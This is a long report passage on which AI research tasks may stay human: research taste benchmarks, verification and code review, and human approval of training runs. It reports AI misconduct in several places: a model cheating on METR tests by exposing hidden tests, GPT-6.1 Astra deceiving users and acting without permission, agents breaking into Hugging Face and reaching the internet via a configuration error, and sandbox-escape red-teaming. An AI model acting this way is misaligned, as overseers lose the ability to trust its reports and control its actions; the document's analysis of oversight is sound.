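Nobody has a quick way to score the choice of a problem, so TastyBench uses citations instead. Mahajan and colleagues collected 200 papers on training language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The papers were from early 2024, and each had at least 20 citations. They kept the 38 that proposed new algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning, and ranked them by how fast they gained citations over their first 15 months.

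A language model then extracted the core idea of each paper from its abstract, leaving out the results. Each model being tested compared the ideas two at a time, and its choices produced a ranking. A model's score was the correlation between its ranking and the one based on citations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and some weaker open models all did about equally badly. Asking which project to pursue or which would gain citations fastest made no difference, and longer summaries hardly helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.525 when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results. Mahajan and colleagues take this score as a rough minimum for superhuman taste and are confident that the models did not have such taste.

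It is uncertain whether the models were worse than people, because no person took the test. A paragraph about an idea may not contain enough information to predict how often the paper will be cited. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that citations also depend on authors' prestige and access to compute. Every paper in the test had been published and cited at least 20 times, so the test leaves out the failures that good taste should help a researcher avoid.

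TASTE includes a human comparison. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of AI-written safety proposals on which a researcher had expressed a strong preference after discussion. Other researchers would agree with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time. Almost all the models scored close enough to 50% that they may have been guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at other work.

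This is some evidence that taste does not automatically improve along with other abilities. But nobody carried out the proposals, and the benchmark rewards agreement with the researchers, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose points whenever it disagreed with them.

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) let models choose their own research questions. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, forecast their results, and ranked them by how worthwhile they were to pursue. Other AI systems then carried out nearly all of the 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last, and three AI auditors judged their value.

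The models' first choice was the most valued of the five experiments in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But always picking the experiment that a model had written down first would have done almost as well, and models often ranked their experiments in the order they wrote them. Their reading also gave them little insight into the results, since a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the plans forecast the results about as accurately.

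The proposals were mostly sensible and unadventurous. About 44% matched lists of obvious follow-ups that the models had written from the paper alone, and only 5% opened a new direction. But Kanke has no human comparison group, and most of what people propose after reading a paper may be just as obvious. The models also knew that every experiment would run, so they had little reason to rank them carefully. Giving the models a fixed budget to spend on their own proposals, as Kanke suggests for a later study, would be a much better test.

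### Taste in the AI Futures model

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI progress in three stages. AI first takes over all the coding in an AI project, then matches the taste of the best human researcher, and then continues to improve without human researchers. Coding and taste are the only skills the model tracks, and it defines taste broadly enough to include setting research directions. The model therefore assumes that taste is automated last, and its forecasts depend on how long that takes.

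In the model, faster coding lets a project run experiments sooner, while better taste makes each experiment more valuable. The model measures taste in standard deviations among human researchers, and the value of an experiment grows exponentially with taste. If a researcher three standard deviations above the median gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher, an AI system nine standard deviations above the median would get 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7, or about 50, times as much. No human researcher is that far above the median, so there is no human data to check this extrapolation against.

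A separate parameter, m, is the number of times AI's taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Another parameter, β, represents how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the last. If m is then 1.2, taste improves 2.3-fold with each doubling, so the next doubling takes 87% as long. If m is 0.8, the next doubling takes 15% longer. Progress can therefore speed up through better taste alone, with no extra chips, whenever m is greater than β. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

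The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of the model parameters behind these numbers and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The model also mostly leaves out how a person and an AI system might choose experiments better together than either would alone.

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, guessed that taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of general capability. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn measured a doubling every 4.6 points since December 2025. Replacing the guess with this figure in the model raises the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88%.

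Jaffe and Sherburn present this as a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. The extrapolation assumes that the recent trend continues and that the parts of taste TasteVal leaves out, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast. If choosing problems improves more slowly, 88% is too high.

### Whether taste will lag behind other skills

Anthropic suggests that taste may be just another skill that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire, like explaining why a joke is funny, which models used to do badly. It also argues that most progress in AI is incremental, and that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. On this view, a laboratory could make a lot of progress with decent judgement and many experiments.

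AI may learn research taste faster than people do. A person sees perhaps 20 projects in a decade, but a model could train on the records of every project in a company. Jaffe and Sherburn add that AI companies may not yet be training directly for taste, so progress could speed up once they do.

The opposing argument is that training needs a score, and good taste is hard to score. Agents can practise making a program faster thousands of times a day because a clock measures every attempt. It may take years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, and by then the methods that made it attractive may be out of date. A company could instead train a model on experts' preferences, but the model would also learn the experts' mistakes. In *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research*, a developer who tests models by having them reproduce an old paper expects them to overcome every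 obstacle within a year except ideas and taste, which are harder to test, though the developer thinks these may not matter much. Anthropic accepts that the judgement separating a great researcher from a competent one might not come from more compute and data.

Much of this disagreement is about whether taste that models acquire on quickly scored problems carries over to problems without a score. In one TasteVal experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, so models had to work out for themselves what counted as progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. The human baseline still came from experts who could see their scores, so the comparison is unfair to the models.

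Hiding the score roughly halved both models' multipliers, which supports the view that models depend on quick feedback. But the newer model's multiplier was still about nine times the older one's, much the same ratio as when both could see their scores. If taste without a score were improving more slowly than other abilities, hiding the score should have reduced the newer model's advantage. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only two models and four problems, but it suggests that taste in designing experiments is improving along with other abilities. It doesn't show whether taste in choosing problems is improving too, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose all four.

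## Checking results: code review, rejected papers and scores that mislead

Once a team has chosen and run an experiment, someone has to establish whether the result is right. Checking becomes a holdout if machines speed up production while people check at the same pace as before. Suppose each engineer in a team spends 36 hours a week writing code and four hours reviewing colleagues' code. If the team starts to produce eight times as much code and reads it just as carefully, each engineer needs 32 hours a week for review. At ten times as much code, review takes up the whole week, and faster coding adds nothing more. (This is Amdahl's law, with review as the part that does not speed up.)

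### When checking is easier than producing

Some results are much easier to check than to produce. A mathematician may need years to find a proof, but once it is written in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can quickly confirm that each step follows from the earlier ones. In the nanoGPT speedrun, an idea can take days to develop, while timing the new program takes minutes.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists three properties of a good check: its verdicts are accurate, it takes far less work than producing what it checks, and it keeps working when an AI system trains to pass it. According to the paper, only proof checkers, program execution and the rules of a game have all three. Human raters and AI judges lack the third, because a system that trains hard enough against them learns to win approval for false claims.

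A weak check also wastes production. Suppose an AI system produces N candidate ideas whose quality follows a bell curve, and a laboratory keeps the one that scores best on its check. If ρ is the correlation between the score and true quality, the expected quality of the chosen idea is

ρ × expected quality of the best of N

measured in standard deviations above the average idea. With a perfect check, ten candidates are enough to get an idea 1.54 standard deviations above average. With ρ at 0.5, the laboratory needs nearly 600 candidates to do as well. Even this is optimistic, since the formula assumes that the check stays equally accurate however hard the system tries to satisfy it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, similarly concludes that extra computing helps only when a suitable check can show that it made the results more correct.

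Research findings are harder to check than proofs or running times because they should be true, new and important. An experiment can produce a correct number and still support a false conclusion, for example if the researcher compared a new method with a badly tuned old one. Checking that a finding is new requires knowing what others have done, and its importance may become clear only after years of further work. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that readers can't tell whether a result is reliable from how polished the writing is, since AI generates plausible text. Each reader also has to reconstruct the argument. If that takes five hours, a hundred careful readers will take 500 hours to check one paper.

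### Code review

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says human review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew, but it gives no figures for how long changes waited or how carefully people read them. It also warns that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure only quantity. Staff now also come up with far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue.

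*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence from 802 developers at a mid-sized software company, followed from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output per engineer within a year, measured by merged pull requests. (A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before merging it.) Pull requests per active developer reached 2.09 times the level of early 2025, but code review also changed.

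| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company also had more developers by the end, so the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each one roughly doubled. Reviewers handled most of the extra pull requests by approving them without comment. The median reviewer still commented on only about three a month.

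These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by roughly two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. If the company had insisted on human comments for 39% of pull requests, as before, the same amount of commenting would have supported 1.7 times the original volume instead of 3.1 times. Human review therefore limited output only while the company kept its old standard.

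It is unclear what harm, if any, the lower standard did. The share of changes that undid earlier ones (reverts) did not rise. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures miss outages, undiscovered bugs and code that is harder to maintain. The old reviews may have caught few serious problems, the AI reviewers may have caught those problems instead, or the damage may not have appeared yet.

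Where people still reviewed AI-written code, their review remained a slow step. Pull requests containing such code took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. He et al. found no increase in rounds of revision. However, a study of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

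The company was unusually favourable to AI and let its developers use the tools without limit, but human review is also sparse elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such a trace. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific users of AI probably account for it. Among contributors classed as fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests people made with AI were closed without explicit review.

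### Two rejected papers

Software usually comes with tests, but the main check on a research paper is the opinion of other researchers, who often disagree. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. AI-generated papers make the problem worse, because an AI developer can submit many and report only the acceptances.

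Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, therefore asked people who had already spent months on a question to judge an AI system's answer to it. They chose two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions, one on the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and one on detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it has seen before. For each question, an agent built on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credits for chips. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers.

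The agents did all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, fixed crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and similar to their own first ones. But they scored the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, found its experiments bizarre and thought the agent had made its choices after seeing the results. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, failed to find a useful one, and concluded that none existed. Both reviewers thought the papers contributed little new and were very hard to read.

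Much of this came from poor checking. The agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, and abandoned the ideas that failed. They did not recognise that such tests could not rule out an idea or support a paper.

Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewing system never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed the fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike, mostly responding with caveats. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts.

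These reviews do not show that AI can judge research. Both papers were bad, so a system that rejected everything would have been right both times. A better test would be to run the same reviewers on the original human papers and on others of middling quality.

The experiment also shows how expensive expert checking can be. Each agent used about $1,000 to $1,200 of its $3,000, not counting chips. Kirgis and colleagues say that grading in this depth takes an expert days. At $120 an hour, two days of an expert's time cost $1,920, more than the agent spent on its model.

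Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Africa is also a co-author of the study. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways, so the problems are less likely to be due to a fault in the particular agent.

### Deciding what counts as success

An automatic score avoids disagreement about each result, but people still have to decide what the score should count. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon. It detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

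METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model exposed the hidden tests by concealing code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
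|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the highest estimate is nearly seven working weeks and the lowest is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This could underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative. All three methods miss any cheating that METR did not detect.

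METR does not regard any of the estimates as robust, so its staff had to use other test scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to interpret the result. They judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

The same problem could arise whenever a laboratory lets agents pursue a score. An agent that finds a loophole may appear to have made a breakthrough, and the larger the apparent gain, the more a person needs to check how the agent got it. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts by the Opus 4.8 agents to misrepresent their results. That may be partly because their open-ended research had no automatic score to exploit.

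### A model in which verification limits growth

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human verification will limit growth once AI can do most other work cheaply. Their model gives every task a cost to automate, which falls as computing power and knowledge grow, and a cost to verify:

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is an expert's wage and S is their stock of experience. The delay t is the time before a mistake becomes apparent, which is milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling and years for a bad investment. The cost depends on the whole delay, even if the expert reads the work in an hour, because the expert remains responsible until the outcome is known. Experience lowers the cost by helping the expert foresee the outcome.

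A firm automates a task when a machine is cheaper than a person, and can verify the result if the cost of checking is within its budget. Suppose the wage is $100 an hour, S is 10 and the firm can spend $500 checking each task. It can then verify any task whose mistakes appear within 50 hours. More computing power makes more tasks cheap to automate but doesn't change the 50-hour limit. Beyond that limit, firms may use AI without checking its work, especially if someone else would bear the damage.

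The limit can also shrink, because people build up experience by doing routine work. If AI takes over half of that work and no other training replaces it, S eventually halves. In the example, the firm could then verify only tasks whose mistakes show within 25 hours. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. Experts' corrections also provide the data that AI systems need to take over the experts' jobs.

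Catalini and colleagues conclude that society's capacity for verification strictly caps the value AI can create, but their equations support only the weaker claim that machine work must be verified to add to output. Firms can add any amount of verified work on tasks they can afford to verify. The model combines this work with human judgement at an elasticity of substitution of 1, so output has no ceiling. If the two have equal weight and human judgement stays fixed, a hundredfold increase in verified machine work raises their combined contribution tenfold.

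The limit comes instead from the damage that unverified work does:

damage = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × machine labour

The share of work that is verified is s, and τ is the degree to which the AI systems do what people intend, from 0 to 1. Damage grows in proportion to machine labour while output grows more slowly, so adding more machines eventually does more harm than good. With 1,000 units of machine labour, a verified share of 60% and τ at 0.9, the damage is 40 units. Raising τ to 0.99 reduces the damage to 4 units, as would keeping τ at 0.9 and verifying 96% of the work.

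Better AI systems therefore need less checking, if a firm can tell that they are better. It could find out by checking a random sample of their work, although a sample can easily miss rare but very costly mistakes.

Catalini and colleagues also expect firms to buy too little verification when others bear part of the damage. In the model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), owners can pay for safeguards such as hidden tests, which make it harder for an agent to get credit for code that only appears to work. These owners do not necessarily buy too few safeguards given the AI systems they have, but society would still gain if they spent slightly less on AI capacity and slightly more on safeguards.

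### Whether verification stays human

The assumption that people will keep doing the verification is partly true by definition. Catalini and colleagues count a check as machine work as soon as someone can reduce it to a measurement, such as a software test, and call whatever remains human verification. If AI took over 99% of today's checking, the definition would still hold, but the remaining 1% might not limit anything. The important question is how much checking is left for people and how quickly that amount shrinks.

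Catalini and colleagues consider using AI systems to check other AI systems, at a cost that falls as computing power grows. If cost were the only constraint, this would remove the human limit. But they argue that such checking creates false confidence, because the system that does the work and the system that checks it tend to make the same mistakes. They model this as a penalty that multiplies the rate at which AI systems drift away from what people want. The conclusion depends heavily on the size of this penalty, which they assume is large but do not estimate.

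A second AI reviewer catches fewer of the errors the first one missed if the two share blind spots. Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors and the first reviewer misses ten. A second reviewer that also misses one error in ten, independently of the first, would let through only one of those ten. If it shares the blind spots behind half of them, it would let through five or six. A laboratory could measure this overlap by planting known errors in its code and comparing which ones each reviewer finds.

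AI systems can already do some kinds of checking well. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can rerun a published study from its code and data and get the same results. According to Anthropic, success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. Rerunning studies is useful, and people often skip it, but getting the same numbers from the same code does not show that the experiment was well designed.

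Anthropic also tested its automated code reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. Engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the result is good evidence that AI review adds something to human review. It can't show that AI review could replace human review, because we would also need to know how many bugs the AI would have missed among those that people caught.

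Developers still have checking to do when AI reviews code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on a pull request are valid. Using AI for review was not associated with fewer problems with review volume, although teams with too much to review may have been the ones that adopted it. Checking a specific comment could still be much quicker than finding the bug unaided.

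Formal proofs avoid the problem of shared blind spots because a proof checker follows fixed rules rather than relying on a language model's judgement. But a person still has to check that the formal statement matches what the researcher meant. Proofs also can't settle many questions in AI research, such as whether a new training method will still help on a larger model.

Even in mathematical work, results can be produced faster than they are checked. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, used language models to develop economic theory and found that they write purported proofs of false theorems as readily as proofs of true ones. Having two models critique each other's work caught three false claims, but the draft still opens with a warning that its mathematics is unverified.

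Some checks are slow whether a person or an AI does them. If it takes a year to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing, an AI reviewer has to wait a year too. Catalini and colleagues' cost of human verification includes the delay before a mistake becomes apparent, but their cost of AI verification doesn't, which makes AI checking look too easy for long projects.

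## Setting goals and approving decisions: tasks people keep by choice

Even a perfect AI reviewer could only determine whether a result is correct. Someone still has to choose the laboratory's goals and decide whether it should go ahead. AI systems may become good at these decisions too, but people have reasons to keep making them that don't depend on how well machines could.

### Three levels of goals

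A laboratory's broadest goal is its overall purpose, including how powerful a system it is willing to build. Below that is its choice of research questions, such as whether to spend the next quarter on longer memory or cheaper training. The narrowest goal is what a single training run rewards, meaning the score used to rate the model's attempts.

By 2026, companies had delegated much of the scoring. Toner and colleagues report that developers use language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions. An employee of a leading AI company told their workshop that he was generating around a thousand practice environments for training future models with internal AI tools, far more than he could have made himself. At OpenAI, language models score transcripts of a model's attempts, and the scores feed into its reward. People still set the rules for these graders and can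 make mistakes in doing so. According to *A review of investigating the consequences of accidentally*, a commentary with contributors from the safety group Redwood Research, some graders could see the written reasoning of the models in training. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks could learn to hide what it is doing.

People still mostly chose the research questions. OpenAI says people set its research priorities. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested chose their own methods but not the failures they worked on.

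No major company claims to have handed the choice of its purpose to AI, and OpenAI's leaders argue that a company should not make this choice alone. In September, OpenAI wrote that whether to pursue fully autonomous self-improvement must depend on human control and "informed democratic choices" (Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*). On 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). They think society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

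Letting AI write the scoring rules for a model can affect the larger goals that people set. If the rules reward finishing a task more than asking permission, a laboratory could unintentionally build a model that goes ahead without asking.

### What judgement is worth

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb divide a decision into prediction, which is estimating what will happen, and judgement, which is working out how much each outcome is worth. They treat progress in AI as better and cheaper prediction, and find that it makes judgement more valuable as long as judgement is not too difficult.

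Suppose a laboratory has a new model that is equally likely to ask permission often or to act without asking. Users want one of these behaviors, and the laboratory initially has no idea which. Releasing the kind of model they want earns $10 million, releasing the other kind loses $12 million, and shelving the model earns nothing. If the laboratory knows only what users want, or only how the model behaves, a release loses $1 million on average, so it should shelve the model. If it knows both, it can release the model only when they match, which happens half the time, and earn $5 million on average.

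Knowing what users want is therefore worth nothing without a test of the model's behaviour. It is worth $2.25 million with a test that is right 75% of the time, and $5 million with a perfect one. If finding out what users want costs more than that, the laboratory is better off with a blanket rule, and better tests add little.

Human judgement also loses value once machines can predict preferences. If an AI system has learned from past feedback to guess what users want and is right 90% of the time, the laboratory with a perfect test of behaviour earns $3.9 million on average without asking anyone. Asking a person who knows for certain what users want adds only $1.1 million to that average. If the system is right 99% of the time, asking the person adds about $110,000.

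Companies may have delegated scoring first because a system needs examples to learn preferences. They have enormous numbers of answers that people have rated as good or bad, but very few decisions to shelve a finished model. Research proposals fall between the two in number of examples, and the best model in the TASTE benchmark matched researchers' preferences about them only 60% of the time. For some decisions there may be no preference to learn yet, because a company's leaders work out what they want by arguing about the case.

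### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might be capable of cyberattacks at the level its safety policy labels critical.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company says that meeting the new security standards brought great cost and delays. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing new safety requirements, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

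A second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet, which the company then fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Agents thus produced much of the evidence for the decision to resume, which OpenAI's leaders presumably made themselves.

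In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* notes that it was not among the models affected by the September pause. In tests, Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users accurately what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

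Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." A test can measure how often a model exceeds its authority, but deciding what rate is acceptable takes judgement. OpenAI also gave up less by shelving the release than it would have by scrapping the model, because it hopes to train the same base model further.

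On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, and OpenAI treats them as a long-term aim because it doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

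### Someone to answer for the decision

OpenAI's guidelines suggest that people keep these decisions because they can be held accountable for them. Several senior managers, such as the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run, according to the Chinese site 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). The managers in charge of a run would be responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. The company could not fire an AI system, and a court could not meaningfully question one under oath, even though it could read the same evidence and might notice a flaw that all the managers missed.

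OpenAI gives machines more authority to stop work than to continue it. Under the guidelines, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. When a monitor pauses a customer's task in ChatGPT or Codex, the customer may have to review the action before it continues. A mistaken stop usually wastes some time, but a mistaken go-ahead could cause damage that someone has to answer for, so the task people keep is mainly giving permission to continue.

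Ability was also a reason for people to make these decisions in 2026, since it would have been reckless to let Astra approve its own training while its safety was in doubt. That reason would no longer apply if AI systems became clearly better than executives at these decisions. Executives might then follow an AI system's advice almost every time, but customers, courts and the public would probably still want a person to be responsible for the approval.

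### Research that could be automated and research that is

Research can be what Cunningham and colleagues call automatable without being fully automated if a company's rules keep people involved. Suppose an AI system could run a laboratory's entire research cycle for less than the cost of its staff, but three executives still had to approve each large run. Testing the AI system would not show that the research was only partly automated, because the remaining human work depends on the laboratory's rules.

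Such rules can limit how much AI speeds up research. For example, a 30-day research cycle might have 27 days of work that AI can speed up and three days in which people read the evidence and decide what to do. If AI makes the other work ten times faster, the cycle takes 2.7 + 3 = 5.7 days, and it can't drop below three days however fast that work becomes.

| Speedup of the other work | Cycle with 3 days of decisions | Cycle with 1 day of decisions |
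|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | 28 days |
| 10-fold | 5.7 days | 3.7 days |
| 100-fold | 3.3 days | 1.3 days |
| Unlimited | 3 days | 1 day |

Decisions take up 10% of the original 30-day cycle but 53% of the 5.7-day cycle. Cutting one day of deliberation would shorten the original cycle by 3% and the faster one by 18%. Pauses also delay more work when cycles are faster. An 11-day pause, like OpenAI's in September, takes up a little over a third of a 30-day cycle but nearly two 5.7-day cycles.

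In the example, all other work stops while people decide. A real laboratory could work on other projects in the meantime, or approve several runs at once, and so lose much less time. It could also lose more if faster research gives the executives more evidence to read. Oversight also uses computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute of the work it monitors.

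### Pressure to drop human approval

If the other work becomes 100 times faster, a company that spends one day per cycle on decisions completes about 2.6 times as many cycles as one that spends three. Toner and colleagues expect this kind of competitive pressure to make companies automate as fast as they can, even if those companies consider the loss of oversight undesirable. thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, predicts that people will be removed from the loop as soon as they stop contributing to it.

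There is some evidence for this. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control, but it weakened that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI before leaving, argues that the company fixes safety problems only after they appear (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*).

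A company can also keep the rule but lose most of the oversight. Executives who receive ten safety cases a week might approve most of them without comment, like the code reviewers that He and colleagues studied. They would still be answerable for each decision, but if an AI system had written the safety case, it would effectively have made the decision.

However, competition doesn't always prevent a company from slowing down. OpenAI paused training twice in three months and gave up a release while Anthropic had a strong competing model. Anthropic then delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks, and InfoCom says no security incident prompted that decision. But both of OpenAI's pauses followed security incidents, and neither shows that a company would accept a delay in every research cycle for years.

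### Law, audit and liability

A company can more easily keep slow human decisions if its rivals have to make them too. Governments can require these decisions or penalize companies that go without them. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework that explains how its safety practices fit California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. California has since sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until it has safeguards that a third party approves.

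Liability can make it profitable for a company to keep a human review. Suppose a review delays a run at a cost of $30 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The review prevents $50 million of damage on average, so it is worth the delay. But if the company expects to pay for only half of any damage, the review saves it $25 million on average, and skipping the review is cheaper. This problem is worst for accidents that would cost more than the company could pay.

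Even a company that expects to pay for all the damage its decisions cause may not need a person to make each one. If an AI system had a better record than the executives, relying on it would reduce the company's expected costs. Liability is therefore better at keeping someone answerable for decisions than at keeping a person involved in them.

Outside auditors could check whether people are really making the decisions. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that they do not give evaluators the same access as employees, as Altman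 had promised. The announced assessments focus on the models and their safeguards. To detect rubber-stamping, an auditor would also need to know how long executives spend on each safety case and how often they reject one.

Laws can also make it harder for outsiders to stop a company. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic circulated privately. By his account, the commerce secretary would have to personally approve each request to halt training, then convince a federal court that the risk was imminent and that no milder measure would work. The order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. This would leave the decision to stop largely to the companies.

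In their post of 30 November, Altman and Brockman propose common standards to reduce the pressure from competitors. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models crossed agreed capability thresholds. Anews reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for such standards. The main measure of capability would be perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next piece of text. However, InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds, and that outsiders cannot verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published. Until outsiders can verify such figures, a company that takes three days over its decisions has little way to know whether its rivals are doing the same.

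## Whether AI progress can accelerate while some research tasks stay human

A human decision in every research cycle slows the cycle, but progress could still speed up from one cycle to the next. The extreme case is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without more people or hardware. Most earlier models of this acceleration begin after AI has taken over the last human research task, so they cannot show whether holdout tasks would prevent it.

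### When no human tasks remain

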